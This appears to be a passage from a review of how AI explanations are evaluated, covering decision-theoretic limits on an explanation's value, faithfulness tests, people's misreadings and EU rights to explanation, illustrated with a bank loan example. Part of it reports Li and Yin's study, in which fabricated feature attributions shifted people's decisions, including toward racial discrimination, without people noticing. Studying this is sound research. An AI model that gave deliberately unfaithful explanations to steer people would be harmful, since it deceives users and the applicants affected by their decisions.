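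Satisfaction can also be part of an explanation's purpose. Someone who asks why a streaming service recommended a film has little to lose from a bad choice, and may only want to decide whether the film sounds appealing. In the chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues suggest that even a placebic explanation can be enough when a person only wants reassurance that the system acted sensibly. They would give no explanation to a passenger whose self-driving car takes the same detour around roadworks every day. They recommend actionable explanations for important decisions that a person has to make or oversee.

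Who gives the rating may also matter. Most participants in these studies were not experts in the task, and Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that expert ratings are more informative. An experienced loan officer might notice that "it did not meet our criteria" explains nothing, while a new applicant might accept it.

A high rating alone is good evidence that people like an explanation and some evidence that they will keep using it, but poor evidence that they understand the system or make better decisions with it. A low rating can still be useful when performance has improved, because the bank can learn from it that its officers may try to bypass a design that works.

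## Can an explanation's possible benefit be calculated in advance?

An experiment may show that an explanation did not reduce people's errors but not show why. The explanation may have been poor, or people may already have been doing about as well as their information allowed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart, partly before anyone runs the full experiment. It uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate the best score anyone could reach on a task. The difference between that score and people's present score is the most an explanation could improve their performance, and the actual improvement may be smaller.

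### A decision and its best possible score

Guo and colleagues describe a task by four elements:

- The state is the unknown fact that determines which choice is right. For a loan officer, it is whether the applicant would repay.
- The actions are the available choices, here lending and refusing.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. Suppose a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so that the average score is the officer's accuracy.
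- The signal is the information the officer has when choosing, such as the applicant's file, the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

The calculation also requires knowing how often each signal goes with each state. Researchers estimate this from past cases with known outcomes.

Suppose half of all applicants repay. Someone who knows only this can do no better than make the same decision every time, which scores 0.50. Now suppose that half the files are strong and half are weak, and that 80% of applicants with strong files repay, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. Someone who knows these rates will lend on every strong file and refuse every weak one:

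best score with the file = ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.80

No reading of the file can beat this score, because the file doesn't show which of the strong applicants will fail to repay. In general, the best possible score is the expected utility of the best action for each possible signal, averaged over the signals.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing new

Guo and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that an explanation computed from only the input and the prediction cannot improve the score of an ideal reasoner who already has both. SHAP and LIME produce explanations of this kind.

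Applicants with the same weak file and the same recommendation to refuse all get the same explanation, because the explainer performs the same calculation on the same numbers. Reading it therefore can't separate those who would repay from those who wouldn't. If their chance of repayment was 20% before the explanation, it is still 20% afterward, so the best action and its expected score stay the same. This is true for every file, so the average expected score doesn't change either.

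The formal proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing the state, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision. Anyone with the file and the recommendation can produce the explanation by running the explainer, and anyone with all three can recover the first two by discarding the explanation, so the two sets of information are equally useful. The proof assumes that the explainer always gives the same result for the same case, but random variation, such as LIME's, would not help the ideal reasoner either unless it was connected with repayment.

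By the same argument, the AI's recommendation is also worthless to an ideal reasoner who has the file, because that reasoner knows the true repayment rate for every possible file and the model only estimates those rates. Real loan officers don't know the true rates, so explanations may still help them. But the proposition shows that any benefit must come from helping people make better use of the information they already have.

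The difference between ideal and real people is especially large for a refused applicant. In the paper's first version, from 2025, Hullman, Guo and Ustun treat the applicant as choosing new figures to apply with, and score the choice by how close the model's output is to the one the applicant wants. An ideal applicant would already know how the model treats every application, but a real one doesn't know the formula and could learn a great deal from being told that $3,000 a month would have been enough.

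### How people can still gain

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner. Misinformed people form imprecise beliefs from the file, and an attribution may make the file's implications easier to see. Misoptimising people have the right beliefs but don't always act on them, perhaps because they lack time. An explanation can help them estimate whether the AI is right in this case and decide how much weight to give its advice, for example by letting them compare its reasons with their own understanding.

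Both kinds need some prior knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about borrowers or the AI's record has no basis for judging an attribution and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct.

Fok and Weld discuss an explanation that is redundant but useful. An AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path as its explanation. The maze already contains the path, so an ideal reasoner learns nothing from the drawing. But an ordinary person can follow the line instead of searching for the path.

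An explanation might also stop people from counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of their own evidence even when both rest on the same facts. Suppose a loan officer starts at even odds of repayment. The applicant's new job triples the odds and the missed payments halve them, which leaves odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance of repayment, so the officer is inclined to lend. The AI has looked only at the missed payments and recommends refusal. If the officer treats this as fresh evidence and halves the odds again, the chance of repayment drops to 43%, and the officer refuses.

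The recommendation contained nothing new, yet it reversed a sound decision. Amin and colleagues studied advice in general, not explanations, but a note that the refusal rested on the missed payments could have prevented the mistake. Their model gives the actual benefit of advice as a difference:

actual benefit = value of the new information − loss from using the advice badly

When the loss is larger, even an informative signal makes people's decisions worse. A best possible score is therefore only an upper limit.

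### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which the loan task can illustrate. Suppose officers who see the file and the AI's recommendation, but no explanation, are right 65% of the time. They are equally accurate with applicants who would repay and those who wouldn't, and they know nothing about the applicants beyond the file. With an explanation, they are right 71% of the time.

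| Value | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The most anyone could gain from the information in the file | 0.80 − 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Human-complementary | The part of that gain not already present in people's decisions | 0.80 − 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Behavioural | The change in people's score when they get the explanation | 0.71 − 0.65 | 0.06 |

The explanation improved the score by 0.06 out of a possible 0.15, or 40%. An improvement of 6 points might look small without this comparison. If the best possible score had been 0.72, the same improvement would have been nearly the largest possible.

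The human-complementary value starts from the score that an ideal reasoner could reach from people's decisions alone. Here, an officer's decision to lend means a 65% chance of repayment, so the ideal reasoner follows the officers and scores 0.65. If the officers were right only 35% of the time, the ideal reasoner would do the opposite of what they chose and still score 0.65. Their decisions would contain as much information as before, although the officers were using it badly.

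The theoretic value is the same for every explanation that a program computes from the file and the prediction. This limit is a property of the task, as Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, so it can't help the bank choose between an attribution and a counterfactual. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues measure how much information each one carries by itself. Suppose an ideal reasoner who sees the officers' decisions and the explanation, but not the file, can score 0.70. The explanation then supplies 0.05 of the missing 0.15, and the other 0.10 remains in the file. Officers who have the file can still score above 0.70, and in this example they do, perhaps because the explanation helped them read the file.

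*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that a signal can add little to people's decisions either because they already use it or because it is worth little for the task. The theoretic value distinguishes these cases. Officers who score 0.75 when the best possible score is 0.80 are using the file well, while officers who score 0.50 when the best is 0.55 have a file with little information about repayment. Both groups can gain only 0.05, so neither task would be a good test of an explanation.

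In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman advises researchers to check the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and to run the full experiment only if both are high. Checking the human-complementary value requires a pilot in which people decide without the explanation.

The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. If officers were right 45% of the time without an explanation and 78% with it, the behavioural value would be 0.33, although the theoretic value is only 0.30. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of a badly designed task, because people without the explanation could have done better by ignoring the files and giving everyone the same answer.

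Guo and colleagues also calculated the first two values for chest X-rays without showing anyone an explanation. The state was whether the patient had heart dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests. The X-rays contained substantial information beyond the human decisions, worth about 0.12 on the scoring scale, but explanations made with LIME, SHAP and similar cases contained little of it by themselves. However, the researchers derived the human decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, so some of the 0.12 may reflect information that the radiologists reported but the rule missed.

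### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews and a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The behavioural values compare people's accuracy with and without each explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
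| Hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include or touch 0 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | One lies wholly below 0 |

For the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. The real heatmaps and the similar reviews by themselves contained between 26% and 39% of the human-complementary value.

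On the book and beer reviews, the explanations carried almost no information that people's own decisions lacked. The one exception was highlighting evidence for the AI's answer on the book reviews. People's accuracy hardly changed, though on the beer reviews it fell slightly when they saw evidence for both answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that they could have predicted that these explanations would not work by applying their framework beforehand.

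This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they made the calculation after the results were known and for only two experiments. The measure behind the prediction can also mislead. Lai and Tan's statement of the AI's accuracy was the same for every review, so it carried no information about which reviews were fake, yet it reduced errors at least as much as the heatmap did. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such statements can help people make better use of other information. An explanation can therefore help even if it carries little information of its own. A large gain is ruled out only when people are already close to the best possible score.

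*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some evidence from the opposite direction, since it used a related calculation to design an explanation. Its new method, ILIV-SHAP, shows how the features affect the value of information that people's decisions lack. In an online experiment, adding ILIV-SHAP to a SHAP explanation improved the joint performance of people and AI more than SHAP alone or no explanation did.

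### What the random heatmap implies

The random heatmap raised accuracy by 0.07, or 70% of the real heatmap's gain, even though its highlighting was uninformative. A behavioural value therefore measures the effect of showing people an explanation, whatever the reason for that effect. It doesn't show that they used the content. Subtracting the placebo's effect gives a better estimate of what the choice of words contributed:

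0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03

Even this estimate is uncertain, because the two intervals overlap. The gain also depended on the AI usually being right, so a bank that found a gain of 0.10 with a strong AI should not expect the same explanation to help its officers avoid a weak AI's mistakes.

### A model audit with a simulated auditor

Guo and colleagues also tested explanations meant to help an auditor find out how a model was trained. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each case, the auditor saw a prompt and one model's reply, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's activity, each with a short description.

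| Features shown | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The information in the explanations stopped increasing after three features, by which point it was close to the maximum for the task. The auditor's accuracy was still well below that maximum. Guo and colleagues infer that the auditor left much of this information unused, and suggest training as a remedy.

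However, the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the features. The experiment shows how to carry out the calculation, but human auditors might use the features much better or much worse. Also, Qwen was told that it was a security analyst only in the version with explanations. This probably doesn't account for the gains, because the same wording with one feature produced no gain.

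### Must people be able to check the answer?

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's thesis that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They argue that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the state. An explanation that doesn't directly reveal the state can still help people use the file or the recommendation.

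The maze fits both views, because a valid path settles the question and a person can check that path. Stating the AI's accuracy reduced errors without letting anyone verify a verdict, which supports Guo and colleagues' view.

Fok and Weld have more evidence on complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone. They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. Complementary performance occurred in all five tests where they judge that people could verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also occurred when people saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores without any explanation. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results were published, so independent judges might have found a somewhat weaker pattern.

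Verification also takes effort, which an ideal reasoner does not experience. Fok and Weld mention the numerical weights of a large linear model, which describe the model faithfully, though nobody could work through them for one decision. An ideal reasoner would extract everything from such a list instantly, so the list would score highly on a measure of its information. Guo and colleagues partly address this by asking anyone who proposes an explanation method to supply a model of how people will use it. Predicting the actual benefit requires that model, which the best possible score does not provide.

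### What the calculation needs

The bank has to choose a utility before it can calculate anything, and the result can depend heavily on the choice. Suppose a good loan earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a bad loan loses some larger or smaller amount:

| Loss from a bad loan | Best decision without the file | Best decision with the file | Value of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lend to everyone or no one | Lend on strong files | 0.30 |
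| 2 | Lend to no one | Lend on strong files | 0.20 |
| 5 | Lend to no one | Lend to no one | 0 |

In the last row, even a strong applicant's 20% risk of default is too high. The file is as informative as before, but it can't change the decision, so no explanation of it could improve the score.

When the utility is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing signals at every threshold at which someone might switch from one action to the other. If one signal does at least as well as the other at all of them, it is the better choice whatever the utility. They also propose a worst-case measure, which is a signal's lowest value at any threshold from 0 to 1. This value will always be 0, because a bank with a threshold of 0 lends to everyone whatever the file contains. The measure would be more useful over a narrower range, such as the thresholds real lenders use.

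Participants also have to know the utility. Hullman warns that researchers often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. If a bank tells its officers that a bad loan costs twice what a good one earns, they should lend only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. An officer who refuses an applicant with a 60% chance of repayment is following instructions, but an experimenter who counts correct predictions would expect the officer to lend, because repayment is more likely than default.

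The score may leave out some of what people value. A reader of Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected a trans applicant because being trans meant less job security, and who therefore grants the loan. If the borrower defaults, the loan counts in the score as an error caused by the explanation, though the officer may not regret the decision. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the researchers may have specified the decision wrongly. The calculation also needs a true answer for each case, and a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

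Images and text create a statistical problem. No two hotel reviews are the same, for example, so a reasoner who learned from past reviews could match each one to its known label and appear to be right every time. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and treat each group as one signal. They look for the grouping that gives the highest score while keeping results on new reviews close to results on the reviews used to estimate the score.

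Grouping discards detail that a person could use, so Guo and colleagues note that people who see the original material might exceed the calculated maximum. They recommend showing participants the grouped version. Participants in the studies by Lai and Tan and by Bansal and colleagues had read the full reviews, years before the reanalyses. The maximum scores in the reanalyses are therefore estimates that people could in principle have beaten.

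The available information may also depend on the explanation. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers people who can interpret an AI's advice and then pay to find out more. Making the advice easier to interpret doesn't always improve their decisions, because they may look for less information afterwards. A loan officer who finds the AI's reasons clear might not call the applicant's employer, and so might not learn that the applicant has lost the job.

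### Evidence from outside the file

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to an explanation that gives the person new evidence. Suppose the bank's software checks with employers and attaches the result to its recommendation. If this check raises the best possible score from 0.80 to 0.85, even an ideal reasoner can score 0.05 higher, and the limit rises for everyone else. A description of how the software used the file can only bring officers closer to 0.80.

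The same distinction applies to language models. If a chatbot writes its reasons from the applicant's file alone, an ideal reasoner with the file gains nothing from them, however well the chatbot argues. If the chatbot also searches the news and finds that the applicant's employer is closing, its explanation contains information that is not in the file.

Whether an explanation adds anything new depends on what information the reader already has. An officer who sees only the word "Refuse" learns from the attribution that the applicant has missed payments, which even an ideal reasoner would not have known from that word alone. The proposition applies once the officer can open the file.

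New evidence can also be wrong. An ideal reasoner knows how often employers' records are out of date and allows for it, so the check can't lower the reasoner's expected score. But an officer who assumes every record is correct could make worse decisions than with the file alone.

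## Can an explanation help its user and still be a bad one?

If loan officers make fewer mistakes, work faster and feel more satisfied when they see an explanation, the bank has good reason to keep it. But the explanation may misdescribe the system, or the officers may draw conclusions that it doesn't support. The bank has also measured only the effects on its own staff, although the applicant usually has more at stake.

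### False explanations that help

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a program trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce convincing text, but that text may not match what the system did.

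They illustrate the problem with an imaginary heatmap. When the system's answer is right, the heatmap highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they perform better. Suppose the bank's AI is right about 80 of 100 applications, and officers who see such heatmaps accept 76 of its right recommendations and reject 18 of its 20 wrong ones. The officers make 94 correct decisions, although every heatmap misdescribes how the AI works.

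A program could only produce these heatmaps if it could already tell when the AI was wrong. It could then warn the officers directly, which should help them at least as much without misdescribing anything. The example is therefore a poor argument for using false explanations, but it shows that better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested fabricated explanations on people. Participants made yes-or-no judgements with the help of an AI's recommendation and a feature attribution. The four tasks included judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend.

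The researchers collected decisions from 272 people. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict what a person would decide given a case, a recommendation and an attribution. These predictions were correct 65% to 79% of the time. A program then started from random attributions and adjusted them, without querying the AI model, until the network predicted the decision that the researchers wanted. The only constraint was that the attributions had to add up to a total that supported the AI's recommendation.

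In one experiment, the researchers used fabricated attributions to try to make people discriminate. For the reoffending task, they wanted participants to judge that every Black defendant would reoffend and that no white defendant would. Other participants saw the AI's recommendations with ordinary SHAP or LIME attributions. In three of the four tasks, the fabricated attributions made decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures: the gap between groups in false positives and the gap in false negatives.

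In another experiment, the researchers tried to make people more accurate. They chose the target decision for each case by statistically combining the AI's prediction with people's unaided judgement. The fabricated attributions significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic comments, where people with ordinary attributions were already right more than 80% of the time. So a bank that judged explanations only by how many errors people made would usually have preferred the fabricated attributions to the real ones.

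Participants' ratings of transparency, usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the fabricated and ordinary attributions, whichever purpose the fabricated ones served. Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything wrong. This evidence is indirect, because each participant saw only one kind of attribution and had nothing to compare it with. Still, a bank could not have learned from these ratings that someone had tampered with its explanations.

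*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats persuasiveness as a goal of whoever gives the explanation, not a merit of the explanation, and considers pursuing it an ethical issue.

### Would wider tests expose a false explanation?

Defenders of outcome measures can reply that a false explanation will eventually cause mistakes. When the stated reason and the real one imply different outputs, people who believe the explanation will expect the wrong output, so a test with enough varied cases should expose it.

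Suppose the bank's black box refuses applicants from certain postcodes, but its explanations cite recent job changes. In the bank's home city, nearly everyone from those postcodes has recently changed jobs, and few other applicants have. Officers who believe the explanations will accurately predict who gets refused. If the bank tests the explanations in a city where people change jobs often in every postcode, the officers will predict many refusals that don't happen.

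This reply fails if the test never includes cases that separate the two reasons. For example, as long as race and criminal history remained correlated, Rudin's imagined stand-in could mislead people about whether the rearrest model used race.

It also fails if the falsehood doesn't affect the decision. Officers with the imaginary heatmap would keep doing well on new applications as long as the highlighted words accompanied right answers. The attributions that made Li and Yin's participants more accurate could also keep working on new cases if people kept reacting to them the same way.

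An overall error count can also hide harm to one group. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 10 men and 10 women when shown ordinary attributions, and 4 men and 16 women when shown manipulated ones. The total is 20 in both cases. The bank would see the difference only if it thought to count errors separately for men and women.

### Testing faithfulness directly

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by comparing the explanation with the model instead of testing it on users. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model.

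Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a feature attribution by removing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction drops without the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is how far it drops with only those inputs. If the explanation is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

An explanation can do well on a test of necessity and badly on a test of sufficiency. Suppose the bank attributes the refusal to the two missed payments alone, and the tester removes an input by replacing it with the reference applicant's value, which is $3,000 for income and zero for missed payments. Removing the missed payments raises the score from 15 to 25 and turns the refusal into an approval, as the explanation implies. But removing the income and keeping the missed payments gives a score of 20, which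 is also an approval, so the missed payments were necessary for the refusal but not sufficient.

The result also depends on what replaces the input. A model usually needs a value for every input, so the tester can't just leave one out. With the loan formula, two reasonable replacements give opposite answers about which input matters more:

| Replacement value | Change in score from replacing income | Change from replacing missed payments | Input that seems more important |
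|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 points | 10 points | Income |
| The reference applicant's value | 5 points | 10 points | Missed payments |

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this problem in image classifiers. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly a network's prediction weakened as they replaced the pixels each method scored as most important. The ranking changed greatly depending on whether the replacements were zeros, average values, random noise or shuffled pixels. They also proved that even for a simple weighted sum, the set of methods that is best with zeros differs from the set that is best with random noise.

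A reverse test, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between removing information thoroughly and keeping the image realistic. They designed a way to fill in removed pixels, tailored to each network, that improves on this trade-off.

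Unrealistic inputs are a problem because a model's output for them may be arbitrary. If no applicant in the bank's records has an income of zero, a black box's score for such an applicant is poor evidence of how it treats real people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the inputs to within a stated tolerance and the model's training has prepared it for the changed inputs. The bank could prepare its model by training it on some files with the income left blank.

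Recent papers describe removal tests as useful but inconclusive. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two published measures can rank opposite explanations of the same output as better. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treats removal tests as complementary evidence of what a model relies on.

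In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. They made a saliency map for a trained image classifier, replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, and made the map again. If the map explains what the classifier learned, it should look very different the second time.

Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Some maps for these networks still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the picture. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

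*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that this check suits any type of explanation, provided the similarity between two versions can be measured. The bank could replace the weights in its formula, 10 and −5, with random numbers. If its software still produced letters telling refused applicants that their missed payments had lowered their scores, the letters could not depend on the formula.

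But passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of random noise pass easily, because two sets of noise don't resemble each other. A faithful map may also rightly stay partly the same, because the check usually randomises a network's last layers first. If the early layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

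The two kinds of test can even conflict. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly when they randomised the weights, but it predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image much better than several rival methods did.

Despite these faults, a test that an explanation can fail is better than no test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check is worthless unless it can refute the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models and kinds of input, because any simplified account of a model loses some information. An auditor might find that the bank's explainer is reliable for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones.

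### Reading more into an explanation than it supports

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who think it covers more than it does. The counterfactual "with $3,000 you would have got the loan" is true of the refused applicant, but it mentions only income, so a reader might conclude that income mattered most. Compared with the reference applicant, this applicant lost twice as many points for missed payments as for income.

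In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input varied while the others stayed the same.

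For each explanation, the researchers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a certain input had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that input increased, and how the applicant could reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

The participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed and often worked out an answer from their own assumptions:

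- Four people thought the attribution showed which way to change an input.
- Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- All nine judged the importance of an input from the slope or shape of its curve.

The first of these mistakes could easily harm an applicant. Suppose a lender's model penalises people with no credit cards and people with many. An applicant with six cards might see that the number of cards lowered the score, assume that six was too few and apply for a seventh.

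*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) examines how people over-interpret explanations that are easy to understand. As a possible remedy, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two explanations together, chosen so that each prevents a misreading of the other. For a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, an attribution might show cholesterol as the largest factor, while a counterfactual might show that the smallest change that would lower the prediction is to reduce blood pressure and exercise more. A patient who saw only the attribution might think that lowering cholesterol is enough, and one who saw only the counterfactual might think cholesterol matters less than blood pressure and exercise.

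The 2025 proposal did not include a user test, and the 2026 interviews suggest that a pair of explanations may not be enough. When the nine participants saw all three explanations together, many kept their mistaken readings. Some took agreement between two explanations as confirming a conclusion that neither supported. A chatbot that answered each question by showing a suitable explanation did not reliably correct the mistakes either, because it never told people why their original reading was wrong.

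Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells the user why the explanation on the screen can't answer the question before showing one that can. They tested it online with 316 participants, who practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two others without the chatbot's help. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

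| Help during practice | With an attribution | With curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note about the explanation | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also showed a more suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

For people who saw an attribution, the full chatbot raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 67.6% to 80.4%. It therefore did more than make them cautious, because choosing "cannot tell" more often would by itself have lowered their accuracy on those questions. Participants took the test soon after practising, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

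The explanations that people misread would have scored better on time and satisfaction. Participants without a chatbot finished in about 10 minutes on average, and the others in about 16. Participants who learned the limits of an attribution but didn't get a second explanation rated the attribution as less detailed than participants without a chatbot did.

Error counts might not reveal a misreading either, since an officer who overestimates the importance of income can still make the right decision. Other misreadings could have serious consequences. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who treats an explanation's list of factors as if it were the prediction. The AI predicts a low risk of reoffending, but the judge throws out a plea agreement because the explanation lists unstable employment, a lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important factors.

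Xuan and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include questions that users can't answer from the explanation. Defenders of outcome measures can accept this, because the questions still test an effect on users. But they would then be measuring what people understand as well as errors, time and satisfaction.

### When someone is owed an explanation

The bank tests explanations on loan officers but not on applicants. An officer who uses an attribution to decide cases quickly and accurately may still send refused applicants letters that give them no grounds for an appeal.

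Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider when society obliges people to explain their decisions. It can't demand an explanation every time, because explaining takes effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They identify three conditions:

- **The decision affects someone else.** Investors who lose their own money needn't explain their strategy, but a client whose money they lost may be entitled to an explanation.
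- **It would be useful to know about an error.** The affected person might get compensation, for example, or a better decision next time. A casino has no such use for a winning gambler's reasons, since it can't recover the money and the situation won't be repeated.
- **There is some reason to suspect an error.** A lender may have failed to check the applicant's credit report, or two similar applicants may have received different decisions. The decision-maker may also stand to gain from deciding badly.

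The conditions can be met to different degrees, so strong suspicion can justify demanding an explanation even when the harm is minor. None of them depends on whether the explanation helps the person who made the decision.

The third condition is hard to meet for automated decisions. If the bank has recorded a missed payment by mistake, the applicant may have no reason to suspect this until the bank explains the refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in some US disputes over jobs and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender are enough to require an explanation from the decision-maker. But a single applicant is unlikely to have such statistics about a bank.

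Under European law, an applicant can ask for an explanation without first suspecting an error. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

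The Court held that the person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this requirement. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does, may be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

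This ruling entitles people to explanations that are both faithful and useful. If the model never used employment stability, a letter citing it would not describe the procedure actually applied, however satisfied the applicant was with the letter. A faithful account that the applicant couldn't follow would also be inadequate, because the Court connected the right to information with the person's ability to contest the decision.

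Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article can therefore apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

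Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It is less clear whether the delay extends to Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it doesn't. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Applicants may therefore find the right difficult to use before December 2027.

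### Which faults would the usual measures reveal?

Martens and colleagues list seven root causes of bad explanations and illustrate each with credit scoring. The last column of the table is about whether a bank would discover each fault by measuring its loan officers' errors, time and satisfaction.

| Fault | Example | Would tests on loan officers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites employment stability, which the model doesn't use | Only if the false reason leads officers to make worse decisions |
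| Irrelevant | It lists every input, though most had no effect | Probably, because it takes longer to read |
| Unstable | Two runs on the same case pick out different inputs | Only if officers see both runs |
| Incoherent | An applicant with no technical knowledge receives SHAP values | No, if the officers understand them |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold | No |
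| Unnecessary | It ranks 100 inputs when the applicant only needs to know that $200 more income would be enough | Probably, if officers have to read it too |
| Cherry-picked | It omits the fact that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man | No |

Probably only two of the seven faults would show up, and both waste the officers' time. The table doesn't show how much harm the other five do in practice. Martens and colleagues call for research into how often each fault occurs and how serious it is.

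The bank could detect some of the others by testing more people or counting more costs. If it surveyed applicants, it would soon learn that SHAP values confuse them. Its accounts would reveal some unnecessary explanations that its users never read. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that spends $0.01 explaining each of 100 million transactions a day, including those it did not flag as fraudulent. That would cost $1 million a day, mostly for explanations that customers don't want.

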